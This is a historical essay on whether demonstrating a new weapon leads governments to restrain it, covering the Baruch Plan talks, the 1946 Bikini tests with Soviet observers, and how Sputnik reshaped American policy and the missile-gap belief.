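A spy's report can be a plant, and collecting more reports from the same place can't easily rule that out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beria saw a one in three chance that the Americans were close to a working bomb, and thought he was twice as likely to receive such reports if they were close as if they were deceiving him. The reports would then raise his estimate only to one in two. The Americans could not have faked the destruction of Hiroshima, so it would have raised his estimate close to certainty. If he was willing to spend enormous sums only on a near certainty, the explosion would have persuaded him to spend them, although it gave him far less technical information than his files did.

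Bohr wrote to Roosevelt in September 1944 that any leaked news of American success, "however scanty", had probably already intensified work elsewhere. A Soviet journal published the letter in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985).

Spies had given the Soviet Union plans for the bomb but had not convinced its leaders that the plans were worth carrying out. A country in that position can act on proof that a weapon works faster than one that has to start from nothing, so leaked designs may make a demonstration more helpful to a rival. They make it less helpful only if the rival's leaders already believe them.

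Governments without spies in Los Alamos learned from Hiroshima both that the project existed and that it had succeeded, and the Smyth Report gave them a place to begin. On 17 August 1945, Sweden's military command asked its defence researchers to find out what they could about atomic bombs. In October France set up an atomic energy commission. France did not become a nuclear power until 1960. Sweden had its own uranium and an advanced weapons research programme, but made a political decision in the 1960s to give the programme up.

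How much of its lead the United States would have lost by showing the bomb to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945 therefore depends on the alternative. Letting Soviet scientists watch Trinity would have given Stalin certainty three weeks earlier than Hiroshima did, a very small loss in a four-year programme. But Franck's committee preferred years of silence if agreement was unlikely. Compared with that, the loss could have been much larger, perhaps close to a month of lead for every month that Beria would otherwise have gone on doubting his agents. Fuchs had watched the test, however, and nobody can know how long Beria would have kept doubting after Fuchs reported on it.

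## The Bikini tests and the failure of international atomic control

After August 1945, it was public knowledge that the atomic bomb worked. In November, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that the bomb had given mankind "means of destruction hitherto unknown", that no adequate military defence existed, and that no nation could keep a monopoly of it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, reports that the Soviet government accepted the principles of this declaration in December. In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. The commission's talks were the first real test of the demonstration argument's third premise, that governments convinced of a weapon's power will choose to restrain it.

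### The scientists' movement and the Acheson-Lilienthal report

The Manhattan Project's scientists could now make their case in public. They formed associations, gave radio talks and wrote for magazines, and in the last three months of 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) credits them with shaping the main American proposal, but adds that politicians and diplomats often thought them naive. The diplomat George Kennan said they were as innocent in politics as "six-year-old maidens". The scientists also put far more effort into fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home than into examining plans for international control.

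Most Americans wanted an agreement but did not want to give anything up for it. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. A month later, 67 per cent liked the idea of the great powers agreeing never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the United Nations Security Council.

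Byrnes, now Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. By the end of 1945 he had found that it did not, and he turned to a plan for international control in stages. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, which gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, taught the others the science and did much of the drafting.

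*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that a ban policed by inspectors would not work. The first steps in making bomb material are the same as those in making fuel for power stations, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with plants it was allowed to run. The report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors who found such a plant in a government's hands would then not need to judge its purpose.

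The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its own soil if the agreement collapsed. Governments could still run power stations on fuel diluted to make it useless for bombs, an idea Franck's committee had also suggested. Dilution proved a much weaker safeguard than the consultants had hoped.

Acheson's committee also accepted that even discussing the plan could help a rival build a bomb. Other countries would need some technical information to judge whether the plan was workable, and the committee estimated that this could shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. It said the plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage", but did not say when.

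### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and got permission to change it. His speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. It also added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the rules. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a punishment, so Baruch proposed to abolish the veto for atomic violations.

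Baruch told the delegates that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb", and that a country would need more than words before it gave up a winning weapon. He was explaining why the United States wanted guarantees, but a Soviet delegate could have used the same argument to justify building a bomb. Time reported that the delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

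Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He proposed that all countries sign a ban and destroy their bombs within three months of its taking effect, though only the United States had any. Committees under the Security Council, where the veto would remain, would work out arrangements for compliance.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks |
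| American bomb-making | Continues until the control system works | Stops when the ban takes effect |
| Dangerous plants | The authority runs them | Governments keep them |
| Punishment of violators | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |
| Who takes the larger risk first | The Soviet Union | The United States |

### Who would go first

The American plan asked the Soviet government to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have left after the first stage having given up very little. The Soviet Union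 could not have taken its information back, and a survey of its mines would also have helped American officers choose targets.

Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American officials feared this partly because their army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and many in Washington saw the bomb as a substitute for the troops who had left Europe. But the United States would have lost less than it seemed, because it would still have had the factories and engineers to make more bombs, and it had far fewer to give up than most people imagined. Wellerstein (2016), in *Operation Crossroads at 70*, puts the stockpile at about ten bombs that summer, whereas an American war plan from January had assumed 196. Truman was shocked when he learned the true number in 1947.

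Baruch and Gromyko argued in public mostly about the veto, which mattered less than the order of the steps. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, regardless of any vote in the Security Council. But Baruch had stressed the importance of the veto issue to Americans so strongly that he could hardly compromise on it afterwards.

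Better staging might have shared the risks more evenly, but it would not have solved the problem of inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argue that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. To be sure there was no secret bomb project, Americans would have needed to travel widely in the Soviet Union, whose rulers considered such access a mortal danger.

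### Operation Crossroads

While the delegates argued in New York, the United States exploded two more atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of observers from the same governments. These tests, called Operation Crossroads, came closer to the Franck proposal than anything else a government has carried out, but they grew out of a quarrel between armed services. Air force leaders wanted to sink captured Japanese ships with atomic bombs to show that navies were out of date, and the Navy agreed to tests hoping to show the opposite.

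The first explosion was due on 15 May. Senator Scott Lucas complained of a "grandiose display of atomic power", and Truman postponed it to 1 July because it would have clashed with the United Nations talks. It came seventeen days after Baruch's speech, in the middle of the argument over his plan. The Navy had meanwhile moved Bikini's 167 inhabitants to an island with too little food and water. The islanders expected to return after the tests, but later explosions left the atoll almost uninhabitable.

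The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) describes a task force of 42,000 people and more than ninety target ships, anchored close together in the lagoon. In the first test, Able, an aircraft dropped a Nagasaki-type bomb, which exploded above the fleet with a force of 23,000 tons of TNT. The bomb missed its aiming point by 1,500 to 2,000 feet and destroyed a ship full of measuring instruments. Five ships sank, and about forty others were damaged.

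The second test, Baker, took place underwater on 25 July. It threw a million tons of water more than a mile into the air and sank nine ships, including a battleship and an aircraft carrier. The water that fell back was so radioactive that it turned the ships into what the military's evaluation board called "radioactive stoves". Four days later, inspection parties still could not safely spend much time on the ships at the centre. All the pigs on the target ships died within a month. Sailors tried to scrub the surviving ships clean until 10 August, when the task force's commander, Admiral William Blandy, gave in to his safety adviser and stopped the work.

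### The Soviet observers

The twenty-two foreign observers watched from the ship *Panamint*. The two from the Soviet Union were the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov and Semyon Alexandrov, who led the search for uranium for the Soviet bomb project. The Americans probably used the voyage to gather intelligence on them. Alexandrov told an American scientist that the test was meant "to frighten the Soviets" but that they were "not afraid", and that Soviet aircraft could easily bomb American cities.

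He and Meshcheryakov also rejected the Baruch Plan because it left the United States too powerful. When an American reminded them that his country had promised to destroy its bombs, they answered, "But we don't believe you." The Franck Report had predicted this distrust, though the two Soviet officials might well have said the same even if the United States had never bombed a city.

The Bikini tests had the remote site and foreign witnesses that Franck's committee wanted, but the United States had already used the bomb on two cities and could no longer win trust by holding it back. The explosions also came without an offer. Baruch had made a conditional offer in New York, but the tests weakened it because the Navy was plainly preparing to fight with and against atomic weapons. According to *Time*, *Pravda* said that the first test had "undermined faith in the seriousness of U.S. talks of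 atomic disarmament". Some Americans expected the tests to help the talks. James Conant argued that the Russians would be more likely to accept control if the United States stayed strong and kept making bombs.

The visit was useful to the Soviet government. Wellerstein found in Russian documents that Meshcheryakov wrote a 110-page report on the tests. It went to Beria, who summarised it for Stalin. Soviet officials planning their own first explosion later cited Meshcheryakov's experience at Bikini as a qualification for helping. Alexandrov told reporters in San Francisco, according to Time, that his country would test a bomb too and would very likely invite members of the United Nations, but the Soviet government invited nobody to its first test in 1949.

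### How a large explosion came to look small

Before the Able test, many people expected a catastrophe. Paris newspapers announced that the world would blow up the next day, and crowds filled the churches. *American Heritage* quotes David Bradley, an Army doctor at Bikini, on the fear that a chain reaction might consume the Pacific. In January, the *Washington Post* had more soberly suggested that the tests might make surface ships obsolete, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

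Compared with this, Able was a disappointment. The journalists were too far away to feel the blast, and Colonel Lyle Seeman, one of Groves's aides, reported that they were "violent in criticism". *Time* reported that William Laurence of the *New York Times*, who had also seen the Trinity test and the bombing of Nagasaki, noted that the head of the cloud was only 4,400 feet across after five minutes, against about 7,500 in New Mexico. A London clerk told *Time* that he had rather imagined Nelson's hat falling off in Trafalgar Square. The French Communist newspaper *L'Humanité* was pleased that the bomb had "lost some of its prestige".

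People judge an event against what they expected, so the same result can raise one person's opinion of a weapon and lower another's. Before the tests, the Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the bomb project, had warned that the bomb might sink only one or two ships, because it would completely destroy only about a square mile. The bomb sank five, which didn't show what it would do to a city such as Chicago. But anyone who had believed the warning had reason to think slightly more of the bomb, while someone who had expected it to sink fifty would have thought much less of it.

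Counting sunken ships was a poor way to measure the danger, because a steel-hulled warship can stay afloat with a dead crew. Oppenheimer had told Truman in May that the effect on ships was a "trivial" question, because the bomb's real power lay in attacking cities. The Navy, however, had good reason to count ships, and Colonel Herbert Gee of the Manhattan Project was amused by how much importance its officers attached to those still afloat. Time's *Fair Sample, Fair Warning* added that nobody at war would attack an important target with just one bomb.

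Baker was the more alarming test, but fewer journalists stayed to see it, and its worst effect was invisible. The State Department sent a film of it to the peace conference in Paris, but the ministers were too busy to attend the screening, and the roughly 150 delegates who came were mostly minor officials and military attachés.

### The surveys before and after the tests

A group of social scientists used the Bikini tests to study whether a demonstration changes public opinion. They surveyed Americans nationwide in June and August 1946, using ordinary polls and longer interviews. They published the findings in Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues' *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (1947) and Cottrell and Eberhart's *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (1948). Eberhart (1947) summarised the interviews for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

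By August, 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb. Many were surprised that it had not sunk more ships, but Eberhart reports that this did not change the general belief that it was in a class of its own. Only about one person in a hundred said people had exaggerated its dangers. Journalists were therefore right to report disappointment, but it does not seem to have made the public think the bomb was weak.

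That belief had not made most people afraid either. Half said they were not worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted they were. Among those who were not worried, only one in seven gave as their reason that the bomb posed no threat to them. Most of the others said they could do nothing about it, were too busy, or left it to the government. One man, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel, asked why he should worry. Some found the bomb's power comforting because they thought no government would dare start a war in which anyone might use it.

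This calm is hard to attribute to the Bikini tests. The Spectator (1946) had written on 21 June, ten days before Able, that the first shock of horror was already giving way to an urge to forget. Laurence reported in August that relief had largely replaced awe, but he was describing a mood, whereas the surveys recorded people's own answers. Comparing June with August also cannot separate the effect of the tests from the effect of other news, including the quarrel at the United Nations.

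People's views on what to do about the bomb were more discouraging. A third of those interviewed could not say what the United Nations was for. Most of those who could opposed giving it control of the bomb, which many understood as handing the secret to foreigners. Yet most of these opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon. They had accepted the scientists' forecast without connecting it to the question of control. This suggests that the public needed an explanation of international control more than another demonstration of the bomb.

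### Why the talks failed

In October, Molotov denounced the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly as a device to preserve the American monopoly. But the Soviet position changed a little that autumn. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of inspection. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway's Wilson Center study of the cables between Stalin and Molotov. Holloway doubts that the two men thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the Americans any political advantage from the bomb, and a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose.

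At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. *The Manhattan Project* says that neither side "budged an inch" in six months. That is true of the order of the steps, but it slightly understates the Soviet change on inspection.

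Some critics blamed Baruch for the plan's failure. His demands on punishment and the veto made the plan easier to refuse, but the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would also have let foreigners into Soviet mines while the United States kept making bombs. If Stalin objected mainly to those terms, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have failed too.

Another explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, before anyone had offered him a plan for international control, and he opposed foreign inspectors on principle. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. Given the second remark, Stalin might have refused any offer, or only offers he expected the Americans to break. The United States could have learned more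 by offering to stop making bombs immediately, but nobody in power proposed it.

American leaders were not eager for an agreement either. Many thought their atomic monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage and expected it to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes was enough to produce it, and think that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or much less rivalry in Europe, might have saved the talks. This seems right, though it is a judgement about a single case, and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

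The second premise, that seeing the weapon will convince decision-makers, held for American and Soviet leaders. Neither government refused international control out of doubt about the bomb's power. Baruch spoke of a choice between world peace and world destruction, and even *Pravda*, while mocking New York's atomic cocktails, admitted that Bikini had confirmed the bomb's "enormous destructive power".

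The third premise failed. Officials in Washington and Moscow were convinced of the bomb's power and concluded that their own country had to have it. To prefer control, they would have had to believe that an arms race would endanger them more than the bomb protected them. They could not learn that from Hiroshima, because only one country had the bomb and Japan could not retaliate with one. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race, and most American policymakers were thinking no more than ten years ahead and expected to keep their lead. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout the negotiations, which the United Nations suspended in November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

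## How Sputnik changed American policy

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit, and the United States, which had decided what to show at Bikini and whom to invite, was now the audience. The satellite was a polished metal ball 58 centimetres across, and radio amateurs around the world could pick up its beeping. Within a year the American government had launched satellites of its own, created two new agencies and started paying for science teaching in schools. The demonstration argument depends on governments responding to a new danger by restraining it, so it matters what these measures were meant to achieve.

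### From the first satellite to the education act

Both governments had publicly promised to launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of joint research that began in July 1957. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said on 10 October that Sputnik's launch had not come as a surprise, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). Intelligence officials had estimated in November 1956 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite at any time after November 1957.

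The next few weeks were worse for American prestige. Sputnik 2 went up on 3 November carrying a dog, Laika (Harford 1997, *Korolev's Triple Play*). The satellite weighed 508 kilograms, six times as much as Sputnik 1. The Defense Department then told the Army to prepare a satellite in case Vanguard, the Navy's project, failed. On 6 December Vanguard's rocket rose a few feet in front of the television cameras, sank back and exploded, throwing its 1.5-kilogram satellite some yards away, still transmitting. Officials had scheduled that launch as a test of the rocket, but after Sputnik they brought it forward by several months and made it a full attempt to reach orbit. The Army succeeded with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958.

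Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings from late November to January. He then called for a rocket engine with a million pounds of thrust, steadier research funding and better management of research, perhaps through an independent agency. In February the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run its space projects. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency, on 29 July. On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly a billion dollars for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

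### What Sputnik proved about Soviet missiles

Sergei Korolev's design bureau built the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, to carry a hydrogen bomb to another continent. The designers did not know how heavy the warhead would be, so they gave the rocket extra power. The launch proved that the Soviet Union had very powerful engines and could steer a rocket well enough to reach orbit. In *The President's News Conference* on 9 October, Eisenhower (1957) admitted that this was important.

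A missile must also bring its warhead back through the atmosphere, and the R-7 could not yet do that. Siddiqi (2007), in *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli*, writes that the dummy warheads broke up on both of the R-7's successful flights, on 21 August and 7 September. These failures were part of the reason the Soviet Union could launch Sputnik that October. Engineers needed weeks or months to find out what was wrong with the warhead container, and Korolev persuaded the military that they could meanwhile test the rest of the rocket with a satellite on top.

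The flight did not test the missile's accuracy either. To save weight, the engineers had removed the 300-kilogram radio system that corrected a missile's course in the last seconds of powered flight. The main engine also shut down a second early, and the orbit peaked at 947 kilometres above the earth instead of the 1,450 that Siddiqi says was planned. (Korolev's deputy Boris Chertok remembered a smaller shortfall.) By a rough calculation, Sputnik was travelling about 130 metres per second too slowly, an error that hardly mattered for a satellite but would have made a warhead miss by hundreds of kilometres. Nor could anybody learn from one launch how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

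On 27 August, before Sputnik's launch, the Soviet news agency reported that an intercontinental rocket had flown an enormous distance and hit its assigned region. The head of the Royal Air Force and the American Secretary of the Army were among those who wrongly doubted the report. Once Sputnik was in orbit, many people overestimated Soviet missiles instead. Harford quotes a *Manchester Guardian* editorial of 7 October, which credited the Russians with missiles that could hit any target in the world and with "a great lead in missile technology".

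This supports the second premise of the demonstration argument, since seeing the satellite convinced people whom a statement had not persuaded. But many of them also came to believe things the launch had not shown. Eisenhower was more careful. When a reporter pressed him about the missile test, he replied, "we weren't invited to witness it", and said that nobody could judge a missile's usefulness in war without knowing its accuracy.

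### The polls of autumn 1957

The National Archives repeats the familiar account that Sputnik shocked politicians and ordinary Americans, who demanded more spending on defence and science education. Donald Michael, a social psychologist who had advised the military, reviewed the polls a year later and found a much calmer public, as he reported in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958).

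| Poll | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Did Sputnik surprise you? | About 50% yes |
| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | Is it a blow to American prestige? | 50% yes |
| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | Who will make the next great scientific advance? | 60% the United States |
| Opinion Research Corporation | How does the United States compare with Russia? | 13% dangerously behind; 36% behind but will catch up; 46% at least level |
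| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* | Could the United States launch a satellite within 30 days of the Russian one? | 65% yes |
| Gallup | How did the Russians do it? | 30% they worked harder; 20% German scientists; 15% better organisation; 25% no explanation |

Michael's evidence has limits. Two of these results come from only two cities, and the journalist Samuel Lubell thought that people in New Jersey were hiding their misgivings. Some people may also have known too little to be frightened. In a Baltimore survey, only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many newspaper explanations after the launch hardly changed that. Two months later, an estimated 4 per cent of Americans had seen either Sputnik. Some of them had probably seen something else, since the first satellite was too small to see with the naked eye. According to the Sun Journal, the light people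 saw crossing the sky was the spent rocket, which followed nearly the same orbit.

Michael concluded that the trauma, if there was any, "occurred in Washington and not among the general public", and he made the same case in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960. In the same issue, the political scientist Gabriel Almond found that Sputnik had made many Western Europeans think more highly of Soviet science and military power. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) describes a "revolutionary revision of estimates" of Soviet power around the world, which later American satellites had only partly reversed. Sputnik therefore seems to have changed foreigners' views of the Soviet Union more than it frightened Americans.

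American opinion may have grown more pessimistic over the winter, though. American Heritage cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and long-distance rockets. Similarly, 49 per cent told Opinion Research that their country was behind, but most of them expected it to catch up. By early 1958, more than a third of Americans thought the Soviet Union could wipe out most American cities within hours. By then the public had heard about the second Sputnik, the exploding Vanguard and weeks of Senate testimony, so politicians' alarm may have caused some of the public's fear.

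### Newspapers, senators and the armed services

Michael thought that officials had misjudged the public's mood because they relied on newspapers to gauge it. The *New York Times* announced Sputnik in a rare three-row headline. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three, on the day the city was hosting its first World Series game. Michael thought most Americans felt more like the Milwaukee editors, but politicians in Washington paid more attention to papers like the *Times*. They made worried speeches, which the newspapers also reported, and *Life* magazine printed "The Case for Being Panicky".

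Democrats had an interest in the subject because Eisenhower was a Republican whose strongest claim on voters was his military judgement. In October, Johnson's aide George Reedy told him that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who had accused Eisenhower of neglecting missiles before Sputnik, called for a special session of Congress. Both senators seem to have been sincerely worried. But Johnson's hearings also gave a platform to generals and scientists who wanted more money, and few witnesses had any reason to say that things were going well.

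The armed services saw an opportunity within hours. The incoming Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, was visiting the Army's missile centre in Alabama when news of Sputnik arrived. Wernher von Braun, the German engineer who led its rocket team, told him that evening that the Army could launch a satellite in sixty days. Senator John Butler of Maryland said he had heard that the Navy could launch one immediately. Eisenhower answered that Butler "must have some information that I don't have". He later worried that the services would acquire "squatters' rights" in space by starting projects there, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

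According to NASA's summary, a United States Information Agency report of 17 October found that near-hysteria in America was making friendly countries more anxious. Allied governments depended on American protection and were watching how confident the Americans seemed. Senators hoped to make the country safer by warning that it had fallen dangerously behind, but their warnings gave those governments another reason to doubt the United States.

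### Why Eisenhower was calm

Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", partly because the United States was already building long-range missiles as a top priority and had chosen to keep its satellite separate from them. He had approved the American satellite as a scientific project, and said that nobody had ever asked him for money to speed it up. When Arthur Larson of the Information Agency suggested at the October council meeting that the United States plan to reach the moon first, Eisenhower replied that the country could not set out to beat the Russians in every field.

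Sputnik solved a legal problem for President Eisenhower. His government was secretly developing satellites to photograph the Soviet Union, but did not know whether other countries would accept satellites passing over their territory. According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians might have done the United States a "good turn" by establishing the freedom of space. Two days later, Quarles told the National Security Council that Sputnik had flown over practically every nation and none had protested.

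Eisenhower also had information he could not share. U-2 aircraft had been secretly photographing the Soviet Union since July 1956, and their pictures had helped show that earlier fears of a huge Soviet bomber force were wrong. Explaining this would have exposed the flights. Without that evidence, many people saw his calm about Sputnik as complacency.

Historians disagree about how well Eisenhower handled the crisis. Walter McDougall's *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985) treats Sputnik as a turning point, after which the American government began to organise science and technology for its own purposes on a scale Eisenhower had tried to prevent. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), thinks Eisenhower judged the military danger correctly but failed to reassure the country. Yanek Mieczkowski, in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013), is the most favourable of the three. He thinks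 journalists and political opponents exaggerated the panic, and that Eisenhower cared about prestige but preferred to win it with useful satellites. The polls support Mieczkowski's view of the panic in the first weeks. Divine's criticism still seems fair, because Eisenhower's reassurance persuaded neither Congress nor the press, and he then had to accept programmes he had not wanted.

### What Sputnik caused and what it helped along

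The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis briefly opens a "policy window." People with a proposal ready can then attach it to the new problem, even if they drafted it to solve a different one. Several responses to Sputnik fit this description.

| Response | What existed before October 1957 | What Sputnik added |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 | A proposal from von Braun's team, which the government had passed over in 1955, and most of the rocket | Permission |
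| National Defense Education Act | Education bills that had repeatedly failed in Congress | A military argument for passing one |
| Faster missile programmes | Top priority since 1955 | More than a billion dollars extra and earlier dates |
| ARPA | Complaints about rivalry between the services | The agency itself |
| NASA | A small aeronautics agency with its own laboratories | A new mission and far more money |
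| National fallout shelters | A civil defence proposal | More studies; Eisenhower did not build them |

Explorer 1 is the simplest case of Sputnik changing American policy. In September 1956 the Army fired a rocket to a height of 1,100 kilometres with a dummy fourth stage full of sand. Sixteen months later it launched Explorer 1 on nearly the same rocket, with a working fourth stage. Sputnik overcame the government's objection to using a military rocket, without giving American engineers any new ability.

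The education act passed because of Sputnik, but its main ideas were older. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both from Alabama, had wanted federal aid to education for years. Earlier bills had failed because members of Congress disagreed about racial segregation, church schools and federal control. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of Hill's committee, later recalled suggesting that they call the new bill a defence measure. The act also funded subjects with little connection to rockets, such as foreign languages, which supports the view that its sponsors were using the crisis to pass aid they already favoured.

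NASA is better evidence that Sputnik caused something new. Before October 1957 no senior official was planning a civilian space agency, and Eisenhower at first thought the Defense Department should run the whole space effort. James Killian, whom he had appointed science adviser after Sputnik 2, helped persuade him otherwise. ARPA was also largely new. Reporters had complained to Eisenhower at his press conference about duplicated missile programmes, but McElroy created the agency only after Sputnik had made the rivalry between them embarrassing.

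Having a plan ready was not enough, as the proposal for fallout shelters shows. Experts supported it, its cost had been estimated and Congress was frightened, but Eisenhower disliked the expense and the idea of reorganising civilian life around a nuclear war.

### The Gaither report and the missile gap

The case for shelters came from a secret study that began before Sputnik. The National Security Council authorised it in April 1957, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and it is usually named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. Its members soon widened it to include the bomber force. Robert Sprague, who succeeded Gaither, explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986) that they thought the Soviet Union would probably not launch a surprise attack if the bombers were safe from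 one, and that this would protect civilians better than anything else.

The Security Resources Panel (1957) reported on 7 November, four days after Sputnik 2. It thought that the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing intercontinental missiles. By 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch a missile attack to which American bombers would be almost completely vulnerable. The panel wanted the first American force of intercontinental missiles increased from 80 to 600. It estimated that the most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and that shelters and other defences would cost $25 billion more. The whole defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

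On 20 December Chalmers Roberts described the findings on the front page of the *Washington Post*. *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* gives the headline as "Secret report sees U.S. in grave peril". Vice President Richard Nixon told the National Security Council that published accounts were "fantastically worse" than the real text, according to a record in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents. He thought most of the recommendations could safely be released, but Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, violently opposed releasing even a summary.

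Keeping the report secret protected little information. On 24 December, Dulles (1957) noted in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary* that he had already given senators everything significant in the report about Soviet capabilities, with a few exceptions. But the secrecy made the leak more alarming, because readers knew that experts had given the president a frightening report that he would not publish, and they could not check how much of the danger was a forecast.

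These forecasts led to belief in a "missile gap", the idea that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Intelligence officers knew that the Soviet Union had a working rocket and a strong industry, so they estimated how many missiles it could build if it tried hard. They had little evidence that it was doing so. The U-2 flights covered only part of the country and ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot one down. Satellites did not return their first pictures until that August.

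| Date of national estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 by mid-1959 at the latest, and 500 two or three years after the first ones |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in existence |

Even the last figure was too high. The Soviet Union had only about four operational launch pads for the R-7, which was a good satellite launcher but a poor weapon, because it needed a huge pad and many hours of preparation. By the autumn of 1961 the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles, as well as submarines carrying shorter-range ones, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

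The belief in a missile gap was corrected too late to affect the 1960 election. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap and on Eisenhower's tight military budgets, as Spiked's *Sputnik* (2007) describes. In February 1961 his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no gap. The administration still expanded the missile programme, and the United States eventually deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. By then generals, manufacturers and members of Congress had other reasons to want the missiles, so evidence against the gap did not end the programmes that fear of it had helped to start.

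### How Soviet leaders discovered what they had

Allen Dulles told the council on 10 October that Sputnik was one of three planned propaganda moves, together with the missile announcement and a hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet evidence suggests the effort was less organised than that. Korolev wanted an audience and insisted that "the whole world should hear" the signals, even on the most dilapidated receiver. But he had to press reluctant officials for permission, and his best argument was that the Americans might launch first.

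The race Sergei Korolev was trying to win was partly imaginary. He was wrongly told that a US Army rocket flight in September 1956 was a failed attempt to launch a satellite, and this helped persuade him to replace a large scientific satellite with a simple ball. A year later, he saw that the head of the Vanguard project would present a paper at a Washington conference, and he took its title, which mentioned a satellite over the planet, as a sign of a secret launch. The KGB found no evidence of one, but he still moved his own launch from 7 October to 4 October.

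Soviet leaders learned from the foreign reaction how valuable Sputnik was. In The Moscow Times' *Space Race Started With a Cosmic Blunder* (2017), Chertok says that Soviet journalists had waited for orders from the party and received none. Once Nikita Khrushchev saw the reaction abroad, he called Korolev to the Kremlin. According to Georgy Grechko, an engineer who heard the story from Korolev, Khrushchev said, "We never thought that you would launch a Sputnik before the Americans." He then asked for something new for the anniversary of the revolution, a month away. Sputnik 2, which greatly increased American alarm, was therefore partly a response to the alarm over the first Sputnik.

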